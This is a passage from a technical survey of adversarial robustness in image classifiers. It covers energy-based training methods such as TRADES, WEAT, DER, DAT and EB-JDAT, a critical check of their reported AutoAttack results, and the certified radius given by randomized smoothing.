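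Robust overfitting is harder to explain. *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2022) links it to strong training attacks and examines whether images with a small loss are responsible. Mirza and colleagues found that such images also have low marginal energy, and that late in training their energies shift the most under attack. Suppose an attack changes an image's logits from (15, 0, 0) to (12, 0, 0). The marginal and joint energies both rise by 3, but the loss stays almost exactly zero, so cross-entropy provides almost no gradient to reduce the shift.

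TRADES, a 2019 variant of adversarial training, suffers much less from robust overfitting. It adds a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the class probabilities for the attacked image differ from those for the clean one. With x′ for the attacked image, Mirza and colleagues rewrite this penalty as

Σ_k p(k|x) · [E(x′, k) − E(x, k)] + E(x) − E(x′)

and argue that TRADES implicitly aligns the two marginal energies. The gap did stay near zero in their TRADES runs. However, the formula does not enforce this. Adding 3 to every logit of the attacked image lowers each E(x′, k) and E(x′) by 3, and the changes cancel, so the penalty misses any shift shared by all the logits.

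### Weighting images by energy

The 2024 paper also tested which training images matter most for robustness. Removing the 6,500 correctly classified images with the highest marginal energy from CIFAR-10 raised the error under PGD about as much as removing the 3,317 misclassified images. Removing the 6,500 images with the lowest energy had less effect. Mirza and colleagues infer that misclassified images matter because of their high energy. That is plausible, but it took almost twice as many high-energy images to get a similar effect.

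Their training method, Weighted Energy Adversarial Training (WEAT), multiplies each image's loss by

w(x) = 1 / log(1 + exp(|E(x)|))

Nearly all the marginal energies were negative, so the high-energy images are those with energies near zero. An image with an energy of −4 gets a weight of 0.25, and one with an energy of −10 gets 0.10. WEAT treats each image's weight as a constant during an update, so the network cannot reduce its loss just by changing that weight. The more robust of WEAT's two versions applies cross-entropy to attacked images and adds the KL penalty from TRADES.

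Under AutoAttack at 8/255, this version scored 49.75% on CIFAR-10 and 25.63% on CIFAR-100, compared with 49.46% and 24.29% for TRADES. The weighting accounts for only part of the CIFAR-100 gain. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-100, the same loss scored 24.59% without weights and 25.43% with them.

In 2025 Mirza and colleagues questioned even that part. Most of WEAT's loss weights are below 1, so they shrink the whole loss. This makes weight decay, which pulls the network's weights towards zero at every update, relatively stronger, and that alone can affect robustness. When the researchers rescaled the loss weights to remove this effect, WEAT's best CIFAR-100 score was 24.26%, nearly level with TRADES at 24.29%. WEAT still led by 1.8 points on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers.

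They also tried deliberately crude weights of 0.00001 for correctly classified images and 0.1 for the rest. Without rescaling, these weights raised accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-100 from 23.89% to 31.91%, but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 20.99% to 17.00%. A gain measured with PGD alone is therefore weak evidence that a weighting scheme improves robustness.

### Penalising the change in energy

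The 2025 paper replaces weighting with a direct penalty, the Delta Energy Regularizer (DER):

max( √(ΔE(x)² + ΔE(x, y)²) − γ, 0 )

Each Δ is the clean image's energy minus the attacked image's, and γ is a tolerance, usually 0.2. When the logits change from (4, 1, 0) to (2, 6, 0), the marginal energy changes by 1.95 and the joint energy by 2. The vector of these two changes has length 2.80, and subtracting γ = 0.2 gives a penalty of 2.60. The penalty also increases when the logits change from (15, 0, 0) to (12, 0, 0), which barely affects cross-entropy.

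In single-step training, DER applies only to the abnormal examples. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Mirza and colleagues added DER to a single-step method that had collapsed to 0%, and it then scored 42.88% under AutoAttack. An older method that adds stronger noise to the training images scored 44.57% without DER and 44.60% with it, so DER helps mainly where training would otherwise collapse.

In multi-step training, they switch DER on only for the final epochs, preferably when robust overfitting begins. These are the AutoAttack accuracies at the end of training, at 8/255 with the same network type and with WEAT's weights rescaled (Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes):

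| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 44.47% | 20.81% | 44.87% | 16.23% |
| TRADES | 49.19% | 24.09% | 48.13% | 16.95% |
| WEAT | 49.85% | 24.26% | 49.93% | 16.99% |
| DER | 47.91% | 24.38% | 47.31% | 17.76% |

DER is more robust than standard adversarial training on every dataset, but its clean accuracy is 2.5 to 5 points lower. It beats TRADES only on the two datasets with many classes, and by less than a point. DER looks better under PGD, with 54.95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 compared with 52.39% for TRADES. In a longer, 200-epoch run, its PGD accuracy on CIFAR-10 still fell by one point after its peak, so DER reduces robust overfitting but does not fully eliminate it.

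### Does a small energy gap make a network robust?

Jiang and colleagues report the average energy difference between each clean CIFAR-10 image and its attacked version, alongside accuracy under PGD:

| Model | Mean energy gap | Variance | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 10.18 | 3.27 | 0.06% |
| JEM | 5.93 | 7.30 | 7.28% |
| SADA-JEM | 2.66 | 3.83 | 43.64% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 1.46 | 0.83 | 55.08% |
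| TRADES | 1.01 | 0.45 | 56.10% |
| EB-JDAT, their own method | 0.89 | 0.31 | 66.12% |

(The 66.12% is probably an AutoAttack figure, since the paper's main results list it as such and give 68.76% for PGD.)

Models with a smaller energy gap were more robust, without exception. Mirza and colleagues found a similar pattern for marginal energy in eight published models with robust accuracy from 49.25% to 70.69%. Jiang and colleagues take their result as an explanation of robustness and build EB-JDAT on it.

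A small gap in marginal energy between clean and attacked images is not enough to make a classifier robust. High-Energy PGD brought accuracy to 0% while keeping their marginal energies similar. The gap can also be removed from any classifier without changing its predictions, by subtracting log Σ_j exp(z_j) from all its logits so that every input has a marginal energy of zero.

The joint energy gap depends on the scale of the logits. Jiang and colleagues do not specify which energy their averages use, but if it is the joint energy they plot, dividing the standard network's logits by 10 would reduce its gap from 10.18 to 1.02. That is close to the gap for TRADES, but the same attacked images would still fool the network. Some correlation between the gap and robustness is also built in, because an attack that fails to lower the true class's logit barely changes the joint energy.

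Keeping *both* changes small protects a confident prediction, because the loss is the difference between the two energies. If DER's penalty is zero at a tolerance of 0.2, the attack has raised the loss by at most √2 × 0.2, or about 0.28. If the true class had a probability of 90% before the attack, it keeps at least 68%, so the predicted label cannot change. During training, though, DER checks this only for the perturbations its attack finds on the training images.

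DER's gain over standard adversarial training is the best evidence that reducing the gaps improves robustness, because Mirza and colleagues changed the gaps deliberately instead of comparing finished models. The gain doesn't show that energy is the right quantity to control. In their tests, logit pairing, an older penalty on the squared differences between clean and attacked logits, scored slightly higher than DER under AutoAttack, reaching 48.37% on CIFAR-10 and 24.52% on CIFAR-100 at the end of training. The benefit may come only from limiting how far an attack can move the logits. Penalising the marginal gap alone would test whether the model's density matters separately, but a network could satisfy that penalty by shifting all its logits together, so there is little reason to expect it to improve robustness.

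## Training an energy model and a robust classifier together

JEM alone is much less robust than an adversarially trained network, and adversarial training alone leaves the marginal energy largely uncontrolled. Several groups have therefore combined JEM with adversarial training. The best resulting networks are reportedly at least as robust as adversarially trained ones, and they also generate recognisable images. It is less clear whether the energy terms contribute to the robustness or whether nearly all of it comes from adversarial training.

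### The first combinations

RATIO (Augustin et al., 2020) combines standard adversarial training with training on images from outside the dataset, taken from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web photographs. It searches within an L2 distance of 1.0 of each outside image for the point where the class probabilities are furthest from uniform, and trains the network to give every class the same probability there. RATIO has no energy term, but later methods reuse its main component, the outside images.

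On CIFAR-10, with L2 perturbations of size 0.5, RATIO had 73.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.4% for adversarial training in the same paper. Augustin and colleagues suggest that the extra images reduce overfitting. The gain may depend on the network. It was smaller in Yin and colleagues' comparison, which uses a different architecture, with 76.25% for RATIO and 75.73% for adversarial training. On CIFAR-100 the two methods were level.

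JEAT, or joint energy adversarial training, brought attacked images into JEM itself in 2021. Zhu and colleagues attack each image by raising its joint energy, then use the attacked image x′ in place of the real one in both of JEM's losses. With x̂ for an SGLD sample, the total loss is

[E(x′, y) − E(x′)] + [E(x′) − E(x̂)] = E(x′, y) − E(x̂)

The marginal energy of the attacked image cancels. Training therefore lowers the joint energy of attacked images and raises the marginal energy of samples.

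Under 20-step PGD with an L∞ perturbation size of 8/255, JEAT kept 30.55% accuracy, while JEM kept 6.11%. JEAT's accuracy was still well below the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported for plain adversarial training under a 20-step attack. It was also slightly below the 32.19% that Zhu and colleagues list for Du and Mordatch's model, which classified only 45% of clean images correctly.

Korst and Asadulaev (2022), in *Adversarial Training Improves Joint Energy-Based Generative Modelling*, trained the classifier inside JEM++ on attacked images. They found that this made training more stable but published scores only for image quality, not robustness.

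### Replacing SGLD with a binary classifier

Both of these methods still depended on SGLD. Yin, Li and Rohde, in *Learning Energy-Based Models With Adversarial Training* (2022), did without it. Their method, AT-EBM, trains a network to tell real images from contrastive ones. To make a contrastive image, PGD starts from an outside image and lowers its energy step by step. The network has a single output, −E(x), which gives the probability that x is real:

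D(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(E(x)))

The loss is the usual one for a classifier with two classes, where x is a real image and x̂ a contrastive one:

−log D(x) − log(1 − D(x̂))

Like JEM's generative loss, the binary loss pushes the energies of real and generated images apart. JEM's loss always pushes at full strength, whereas the binary loss multiplies the push on a real image by 1 − D(x) and the push on a contrastive image by D(x̂).

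Suppose a real image has an energy of −4.07. Then D(x) is 0.983, and the loss pushes its energy down with only 1.7% of full strength. A contrastive image with an energy of −7.07 has D(x̂) = 0.999, so the loss pushes its energy up almost as hard as JEM would. When its energy reaches +4, the push falls to about 2% of full strength.

Yin, Li and Rohde tested whether the stability came from the binary loss or from making images with PGD. They kept the PGD images but went back to the unscaled loss, which soon overflowed even at a learning rate of one millionth. The stability therefore came mostly from the binary loss.

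AT-EBM also failed at first on 256 by 256 pixel photographs of faces. Within a few hundred updates, the network learned to separate the two kinds of image perfectly, apparently from a few crude features, and its gradients no longer led PGD towards anything resembling a face. An R1 penalty, which discourages large gradients of the output with respect to the input, solved the problem. AT-EBM does not use class labels, so it cannot classify images.

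### Dual Adversarial Training, step by step

Dual Adversarial Training (DAT), which Yin and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, puts the binary loss into a JEM-style classifier. E(x) is now the marginal energy computed from the logits, and the total loss is

−log p(y | x′) − log D(x) − log(1 − D(x̂))

The first term is ordinary adversarial training on an attacked image x′. With the settings for CIFAR-10, one update goes as follows:

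1. Take a labelled image, alter it strongly (changed colours, a blanked-out patch), and attack it with 10 PGD steps within an L2 distance of 0.5. This gives x′.
2. Take another real image and only shift or mirror it. This gives x.
3. Take an image from 80 Million Tiny Images and draw a class label at random.
4. Lower that image's joint energy with the drawn label for up to 40 steps, each of L2 length 0.1. This gives x̂.
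5. Add up the three losses and update the weights.

The contrastive image can move up to 4 units in L2 distance, eight times as far as the attacked image. Its movement has no other limit because it is supposed to become a plausible member of the drawn class. In theory, step 4 should lower the marginal energy, which doesn't depend on a label, but Yin and colleagues found that training often diverged when they did this.

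Training has two stages because batch normalisation makes the binary loss oscillate. The first stage is ordinary adversarial training with batch normalisation, and anyone who already has a robust network can skip it. The second stage freezes the normalisation statistics and uses the full loss. On CIFAR-10, the first stage lasts 300 epochs and the second lasts 26. Each second-stage update takes nearly five times as much computation as a first-stage update, but the second stage is short enough that the total is only about 1.4 times that of adversarial training alone.

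DAT doesn't need AT-EBM's R1 penalty because training on attacked images already limits how far a small perturbation can move the logits, which keeps the input gradients small. Yin and colleagues tracked these gradients during the second stage on ImageNet. They stayed bounded when the classification loss used attacked images, but grew by orders of magnitude when it used clean ones. Training was also repeated with five random seeds on each of three datasets, and no run diverged. These results show that adversarial training helps the energy model, but they don't show that the energy model improves robustness.

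### Support without density

The drawback of DAT's stability is that its updates can fail to balance even when its contrastive images have the same distribution as real images. JEM's updates balance whenever its samples match that distribution, whatever their energies are. If real and contrastive images are equally common at some point x, DAT's loss pushes the energy down with strength 1 − D(x) and up with strength D(x). These cancel only when D(x) is one half, which means the marginal energy is exactly zero.

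At the optimum, every image that could occur in the data has a marginal energy of zero, and all other images have zero or more. DAT therefore learns the *support* of the data, the set of possible images, but not which of them are common, so images of a popular car model and a rare one would get the same energy.

Zero marginal energy means that the exponentials of the logits sum to 1. Together with the classification loss, this makes each logit equal to the log of its class probability. If an image is a cat with 90% probability, a dog with 8% and a deer with 2%, the three logits are −0.11, −2.53 and −3.91.

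Yin and colleagues' proof assumes an unlimited network, infinite data and a PGD search that always finds the global energy minimum. Forty steps are far too few to guarantee that, which is probably fortunate, because stopping early keeps the generated images varied. The proof also assumes that training on attacked images gives the same class probabilities as ordinary training, which is reasonable only if no allowed perturbation brings an image close to another class.

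A network that has learned the support of the data distribution should at least be able to detect images from outside it. Yin and colleagues tested this with CIFAR-100 images, altered within an L2 distance of 1.0 to maximise a CIFAR-10 network's in-distribution score. DAT's marginal energy separated these from CIFAR-10 test images with an AUROC of 0.66. Top class probability gave an AUROC of 0.64 for a plain adversarially trained network and 0.75 for RATIO, which is trained for this task.

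### DAT's results

These are Yin and colleagues' main comparisons, all under AutoAttack with L2 perturbations. FID measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better.

| Dataset and network | L2 size | Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | Adversarial training | 92.43% | 75.73% | 28.41 |
| | | DAT | 91.92% | 75.75% | 9.12 |
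| CIFAR-100 | 0.5 | Adversarial training | 72.16% | 47.78% | 23.59 |
| | | DAT | 65.76% | 45.94% | 10.73 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 3.0 | Adversarial training | 64.91% | 39.96% | 15.12 |
| | | DAT | 61.31% | 39.96% | 6.87 |
| ImageNet, WRN-50-4 | 3.0 | Adversarial training | 71.25% | 45.86% | 37.33 |
| | | DAT | 64.45% | 45.84% | 6.23 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L | 3.0 | Adversarial training | 78.25% | 33.38% | 44.46 |
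| | | DAT | 75.78% | 56.40% | 3.29 |

On CIFAR-10, the difference in robust accuracy is 0.02 points, less than the variation between DAT runs with different seeds. In the first four comparisons, DAT generates much better images, but it is no more robust than adversarial training and loses up to seven points of clean accuracy. These results may understate DAT's robustness, because Yin and colleagues picked the final checkpoint by FID rather than robust accuracy.

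The last comparison looks very different, with a gain of 23 points. However, the ConvNeXt network (a recent convolutional design) came from adversarial training against L∞ perturbations of 4/255, and the table tests it against L2 perturbations. DAT's second stage trained it against L2 perturbations for about one epoch. A further experiment shows how much this matters. Yin and colleagues started from the same network and ran the second stage once with each norm:

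| ConvNeXt-L on ImageNet | Clean accuracy | L∞, 4/255 | L2, 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting network, trained for L∞ | 78.25% | 59.40% | 33.38% |
| After DAT with L∞ attacks | 76.58% | 57.94% | 33.40% |
| After DAT with L2 attacks | 75.73% | 51.90% | 56.40% |

DAT with L∞ attacks left L2 accuracy unchanged and lowered L∞ accuracy by 1.5 points. The 23-point gain appears only when the training norm matches the test norm. The experiment lacks a control with one epoch of plain L2 adversarial training from the same starting point, but there is little reason to think that would do much worse than DAT.

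### EB-JDAT, step by step

EB-JDAT, or energy-based joint distribution adversarial training, goes back to SGLD. Jiang and colleagues, who presented it at CVPR 2026, model the clean image x, the attacked image x′ and the label y together, and split their joint likelihood into three parts:

log p(x, x′, y) = log p(y | x′, x) + log p(x′ | x) + log p(x)

Each part leads to a loss:

- **Classification:** the cross-entropy on the attacked image, E(x′, y) − E(x′).
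- **Energy gap:** the attacked image's energy minus the clean one's, E(x′) − E(x).
- **Generation:** JEM's loss, E(x) − E(x̂), with x̂ from SGLD.

In each update, SGLD first produces x̂. The attack then perturbs the clean image at random and takes five steps to raise its joint energy, staying within an L∞ distance of 8/255 of the original. Finally, the update applies all three losses with equal weight. The second loss assumes that attacks push images to high energies, so training should bring them back down to the level of clean images.

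Despite its name, the second loss only loosely fits p(x′ | x). Properly modeling attacked images would require lowering the energy of the observed attack and raising the energy of attacked images sampled from the model. EB-JDAT instead raises the energy of the clean image, so the loss only penalizes the energy gap between the two images, which makes it related to the DER penalty in the previous section.

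Adding up the three losses gives a surprising result:

[E(x′, y) − E(x′)] + [E(x′) − E(x)] + [E(x) − E(x̂)] = E(x′, y) − E(x̂)

The clean image drops out of the total, which equals JEAT's loss. Yet Jiang and colleagues present the link between clean and attacked images as their advance over JEAT. As written, the two methods differ only in how they produce x′ and x̂. EB-JDAT uses five attack steps where JEAT uses one, and takes its sampler from JEM++ or SADA-JEM, two faster successors of JEM.

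The released code may not behave this way. The paper's gradient formulas for the two energy terms follow opposite sign conventions, so at least one needs correcting before they can be added. The code may also alter the clean images differently for each term, in which case they would not cancel exactly.

### EB-JDAT's results

Jiang and colleagues compared EB-JDAT with nine variants of adversarial training, using the same type of network throughout. The strongest of these under AutoAttack were LAS-AWP on CIFAR-10 and DHAT-CFA on CIFAR-100. All figures are for L∞ perturbations of 8/255:

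| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, 20-step PGD | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAS-AWP | 87.74% | 60.16% | 55.52% | 30.77% |
| DHAT-CFA | 84.49% | 62.38% | 54.05% | 30.93% |
| EB-JDAT with JEM++ | 90.30% | 64.88% | 64.78% | 35.19% |
| EB-JDAT with SADA-JEM | 90.37% | 68.76% | 66.12% | 35.57% |

The paper's introduction gives 68.76% as the AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the table lists that number under 20-step PGD. The introduction also claims a lead of 10.78 points over the best earlier method, which fits the AutoAttack accuracy of 66.30% given elsewhere in the paper. About 66% is therefore the figure to use.

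In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 network on the RobustBench leaderboard had 73.71% robust accuracy at the same perturbation size and 93.68% clean accuracy. The top CIFAR-100 network had 42.67% robust accuracy. EB-JDAT is well behind both, but those networks are much larger and were trained on 300 million and 50 million synthetic images, respectively.

For a network of EB-JDAT's size with no extra data, 66% would be an exceptional result. Jiang and colleagues list 63.35% for adversarial training with a million synthetic images on the same type of network. They estimate that this training took about 1,400 GPU hours, compared with 67 for EB-JDAT. The two methods scored about the same on CIFAR-100.

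### What the energy terms add

Jiang and colleagues also trained EB-JDAT with some of its losses switched off, using the JEM++ version on CIFAR-10:

| Losses used | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, L∞ 8/255 | FID | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 88.95% | 62.96% | 173.53 | Epoch 41 |
| Classification and energy gap | 89.84% | 64.69% | 42.57 | None |
| All three | 90.37% | 64.61% | 39.67 | None |

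The two energy terms together add 1.65 points of robust accuracy. The energy gap loss accounts for all of this, while the generation loss mainly improves the images and clean accuracy. The 1.65-point gain is uncertain because the run without energy terms collapsed at epoch 41, while the others completed 100 epochs. Longer training might have narrowed or widened the difference. The clearest benefit of the energy gap loss is that it kept training from collapsing.

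Jiang and colleagues describe the run in the first row as standard adversarial training, yet it beats the best of the nine specialised methods by more than seven points. About four-fifths of the JEM++ version's lead is therefore present without any energy term. They do not explain where this lead comes from. Something else in the training set-up may be unusually effective, or the tests may overstate the robustness of networks trained this way. The same paper's similarly surprising 41.06% for JEM++ would fit the second explanation.

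In DAT, the energy term contributes even less to robustness. Yin and colleagues varied the weights of the two parts of the loss on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy was 75.11% with more weight on the energy part, 75.73% with equal weights and 75.97% with more weight on classification. Clean accuracy also rose as weight shifted toward classification, but the generated images got worse. When both parts used strongly altered images, DAT reached 75.93%, 0.2 points higher than adversarial training. Yin and colleagues conclude that generating good images requires the network's features to follow the data closely, which can reduce robustness.

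Other models that both classify and generate images also provide little evidence that modelling images well makes a classifier robust. SADA-JEM generates far better CIFAR-10 images than JEM (FID 9.41 against 38.4), but its robust accuracy under attacks of L2 size 0.5 is lower (31.93% against 40.5%). EGC, a classifier built on a diffusion model, has an FID of 6.05 on ImageNet, but its accuracy falls from 78.90% on clean images to 13.56% under attacks of L2 size 3.0. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a good energy model evidently does not guarantee robustness.

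### Is EB-JDAT's robustness genuine?

There is little reason to suspect gradient masking in DAT, since its robust accuracy barely differs from that of the adversarially trained networks it starts from. EB-JDAT claims a large improvement, so its evidence needs more scrutiny. Jiang and colleagues report how the JEM++ version fared against each part of AutoAttack separately:

| Attack at L∞ 8/255 | Accuracy left |
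|---|---|
| PGD with automatic step size, cross-entropy loss | 64.46% |
| The same, with the logit-ratio loss | 65.29% |
| FAB | 90.52% |
| Square Attack | 70.72% |

The FAB figure cannot be a sign of robustness. It is slightly higher than the network's clean accuracy of about 90.4%, so FAB must have failed on practically every image. Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients, fooled the network on about a fifth of all images. If a gradient-based attack finds none of these thousands of errors, it is either broken or using misleading gradients. The paper does not investigate which. The two PGD attacks did work, so FAB's failure does not show that the network masks gradients in general, but it does mean that one of the four attacks added nothing to the test.

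A second doubt is whether Jiang and colleagues used the standard set of attacks in Croce and Hein's AutoAttack, which includes targeted versions of FAB and the logit-ratio attack. They say they did, but they name these two attacks without mentioning targets. Untargeted versions would be weaker, which would fit their results. The JEM++ version's accuracy was only 0.1 points lower under AutoAttack than under 20-step PGD, while the gap was between 2.4 and 8.3 points for seven of the nine rival methods in their table. This doesn't prove an error, but it is a reason to repeat the test.

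The reported accuracies are also slightly inconsistent. Accuracy under AutoAttack can't be higher than under any of its four attacks alone, but the paper gives 64.61% for the full set, 64.46% for PGD with cross-entropy alone, and 64.32% when that attack runs for 50 steps. The discrepancy is small and could come from different training runs.

Jiang and colleagues offer four further checks:

- **More steps.** Accuracy falls from 68.43% after one step to 64.97% after 10 and 64.32% after 50. Iterated attacks should beat single-step ones, and here they do.
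- **Larger perturbations.** Accuracy keeps falling as the perturbation size grows, as it should.
- **Averaged gradients.** An attack that averages gradients over random repetitions leaves 64.68%, about the same as ordinary PGD. This check catches defences that rely on randomness. EB-JDAT has no random step at test time, as far as the method is described, so it could hardly fail.
- **Transferred attacks.** Perturbations made on an adversarially trained network leave EB-JDAT with 39.06% and TRADES with 22.57%.

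EB-JDAT's 39% accuracy under transferred attacks would be alarming if the perturbation size were 8/255. Perturbations made on another network should do less damage than those made with full knowledge of the target, which left EB-JDAT with about 64%. Jiang and colleagues do not state the size, but it was probably larger, because TRADES kept 56.10% under direct PGD in another of their tables. At 16/255, for instance, a direct attack leaves EB-JDAT with about 31%, so 39% under transfer would be unremarkable. EB-JDAT beat TRADES under the same transferred attacks, but without the perturbation size, the result can't be used to determine whether gradient masking occurred.

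No independent group appears to have published a re-evaluation of EB-JDAT. A convincing one would run the official targeted AutoAttack on the released networks, find out why FAB failed, and then design an attack specifically for this method. The last step matters because AutoAttack can overestimate robustness. On RobustBench, MeanSparse, which adds an extra operation to an already trained network, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and would have ranked first. An attack adapted to the extra operation reduced the score to 73.10%, below that of the network it was meant to improve. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites work that found gradient masking even in TRADES under certain batch sizes, learning rates and penalty weights, so even a sound training method can produce networks with masked gradients.

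None of the methods in this section proves that any prediction is safe, and even a flawless evaluation would not provide that guarantee. DAT's theorem describes the energies an ideal network would assign, not how far a real image is from the nearest decision boundary. EB-JDAT narrows the energy gap only for the perturbations that its five-step attack finds during training. Certifying a radius would require bounding the change in the logits for every perturbation up to a given size, including those that no attack has tried.

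## The certified radius from randomized smoothing

It is hard to prove a bound on how much a large network's logits can change under every allowed perturbation. Randomized smoothing instead turns the network into a new classifier whose outputs provably change slowly with the input, and certifies that classifier. The proof assumes nothing about the network, so the method works for networks of any size and design.

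### The smoothed classifier

The trained network serves as the base classifier f. To classify an input x, the smoothed classifier g runs f on many copies of x with Gaussian noise added, and returns the class that f gives most often:

g(x) = the class c for which f(x + noise) = c is most probable

The noise adds an independent random number to each of the input's values. These numbers have mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the noise level. If f classifies 90% of the noisy copies of a photograph as "cat", g outputs "cat", and the probability of the top class, p_A, is 0.9.

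This noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. At σ = 0.5, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 length of about 0.5 × √3072, or 28, while the usual L2 perturbation size is 0.5. Moving the image by 0.5 also moves the distribution of noisy copies by 0.5, but the old and new distributions still overlap by about 62%. So for any network, no class can gain or lose more than about 38 percentage points of the vote.

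### The theorem

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g gives the same answer at every point whose L2 distance from x is less than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where p_B is the probability of the runner-up class. Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses this, turning a probability back into a position on the bell curve. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, and Φ⁻¹ grows without limit as the probability approaches 1.

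With two classes, p_B equals 1 − p_A. The bell curve is symmetric, so Φ⁻¹(1 − p_A) = −Φ⁻¹(p_A), and the radius becomes

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A)

The two-class version also holds for more than two classes, because the runner-up's probability is at most 1 − p_A, but it can give a smaller radius than the full formula. If the top class has a probability of 60% and the runner-up 10%, the full formula gives a radius of 0.38 at σ = 0.5, while the two-class version gives 0.13. Cohen and colleagues still use the two-class version in practice because it requires estimating only one probability.

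At σ = 0.5 it gives these radii:

| p_A | Φ⁻¹(p_A) | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| 0.999 | 3.09 | 1.55 |

Each row has a tenth as many votes against the top class as the one before, but the gain in radius shrinks from 0.52 to 0.38. More noise increases the radius only if the network still classifies noisy inputs consistently enough. If doubling σ to 1.0 lowers p_A from 0.99 to 0.85, the radius falls from 1.16 to 1.04.

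### Why the radius holds

Let p(x) be the probability that f returns class A on noisy copies of x, and let s(x) = Φ⁻¹(p(x)). The proof shows that s has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, meaning it changes by at most 1/σ per unit of L2 distance. Class A keeps its majority as long as p is above one half, which means s is above 0. Since s starts at Φ⁻¹(p_A), it cannot reach 0 before a distance of σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A).

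The limit of 1/σ comes from the worst case, in which the attacker moves the input by δ and also chooses the base classifier. The only constraint is that the region labelled A must contain a share p_A of the noisy copies around x. The attacker wants that region to contain as few of the noisy copies around x + δ as possible.

The best choice is to fill the region with points that are common around x but rare around x + δ. How much more common a point is around x than around x + δ depends only on its position along the direction of δ. The further back it lies, away from x + δ, the better it suits the attacker. The worst region is therefore everything behind a flat boundary at right angles to δ. (Statisticians know this argument as the Neyman-Pearson lemma.)

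For a flat boundary the calculation is short. To contain a share p_A of the noise around x, the boundary must lie σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A) ahead of x. Moving the input forward by ‖δ‖ shortens that distance by ‖δ‖, so the new probability of class A is

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ )

and s has fallen by exactly ‖δ‖/σ. Any other region with the same p_A loses no more than this.

With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, class A keeps at least 91% of the vote if the input moves by 0.5 and at least 63% if it moves by 1.0. The guarantee ends at a distance of 1.16, where the lower bound reaches 50%.

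The flat boundary also shows that nobody can improve the formula without further information. For any perturbation longer than R, some base classifier with the same class probabilities would change its answer. Before Cohen and colleagues, two groups had proved smaller radii for the same kind of smoothing. For a linear classifier, the certified radius equals the robust radius. In the two-input example from the first section, a point 0.4 from the boundary has p_A = Φ(0.4/0.5) = 0.79 at σ = 0.5, and the formula returns 0.4. A deep network's boundary is not flat, so its smoothed version may be robust well beyond the certified radius.

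### Estimating p_A by sampling

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from random samples:

1. Run the network on 100 noisy copies of the input and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Run it on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many give the candidate class.
3. From this count, compute a lower confidence bound on p_A.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the candidate and the radius σ × Φ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

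Step 2 uses fresh copies because a class may win the first vote partly by luck. Counting the same copies again would then overstate its probability.

The confidence bound is the smallest p_A that would produce a count at least as high as the one observed with probability at least α, which Cohen and colleagues set to 0.001. If the classifier assigns 99,000 of 100,000 copies to the candidate class, the estimate is 0.99 but the bound is about 0.989, which lowers the radius at σ = 0.5 from 1.163 to 1.145. With only 1,000 copies, 990 of them assigned to that class, the bound drops to about 0.976 and the radius to 0.99.

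An abstention doesn't mean that the input is vulnerable. The top class may have less than half of the vote, or a majority too small for the samples to confirm.

Predicting a class without certifying a radius takes far fewer samples. The procedure compares the votes for the top two classes and answers only if a fair coin would be very unlikely to produce a split that uneven. With 100 samples divided between two classes, the winner needs at least 67 votes. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 samples, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

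An attacker can exploit abstention. A perturbation slightly shorter than R may leave the top class with just over half the vote. The smoothed classifier's exact prediction is then unchanged, but a system that estimates it from samples will often abstain.

### The ceiling on the radius

Sampling limits the radius even when the network never wavers. Suppose all n noisy copies give the same class. If the true probability were p, this would happen with probability pⁿ. The confidence bound is the value of p at which pⁿ = α, so the largest possible radius is

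R = σ × Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n))

For 100,000 samples and 99.9% confidence, 0.001^(1/100,000) is 0.999931, and Φ⁻¹ of that is 3.81. No input can have a certified radius above about 3.8σ, not even one whose true radius is infinite. Taking more samples raises the ceiling very slowly:

| Samples | Highest possible bound on p_A | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
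| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ |

Cohen and colleagues round the ceiling for 100,000 samples to 4σ, which would actually take about 218,000. Reaching 5σ would take about 24 million.

In plots of certified accuracy against radius, the ceiling appears as a sudden drop to zero, at 0.95 for σ = 0.25 and at 1.91 for σ = 0.5. Certifying larger radii therefore requires more noise, which makes the images harder to classify. These are the best ImageNet results in the 2019 paper at three radii, based on 500 test images:

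| Radius | Noise level σ | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

The paper also lists 19% at a radius of 2.0 with a noise level of σ = 0.5. That must be a misprint, because the largest radius that can be certified at that noise level is 1.91. The 19% result probably belongs to σ = 1.0.

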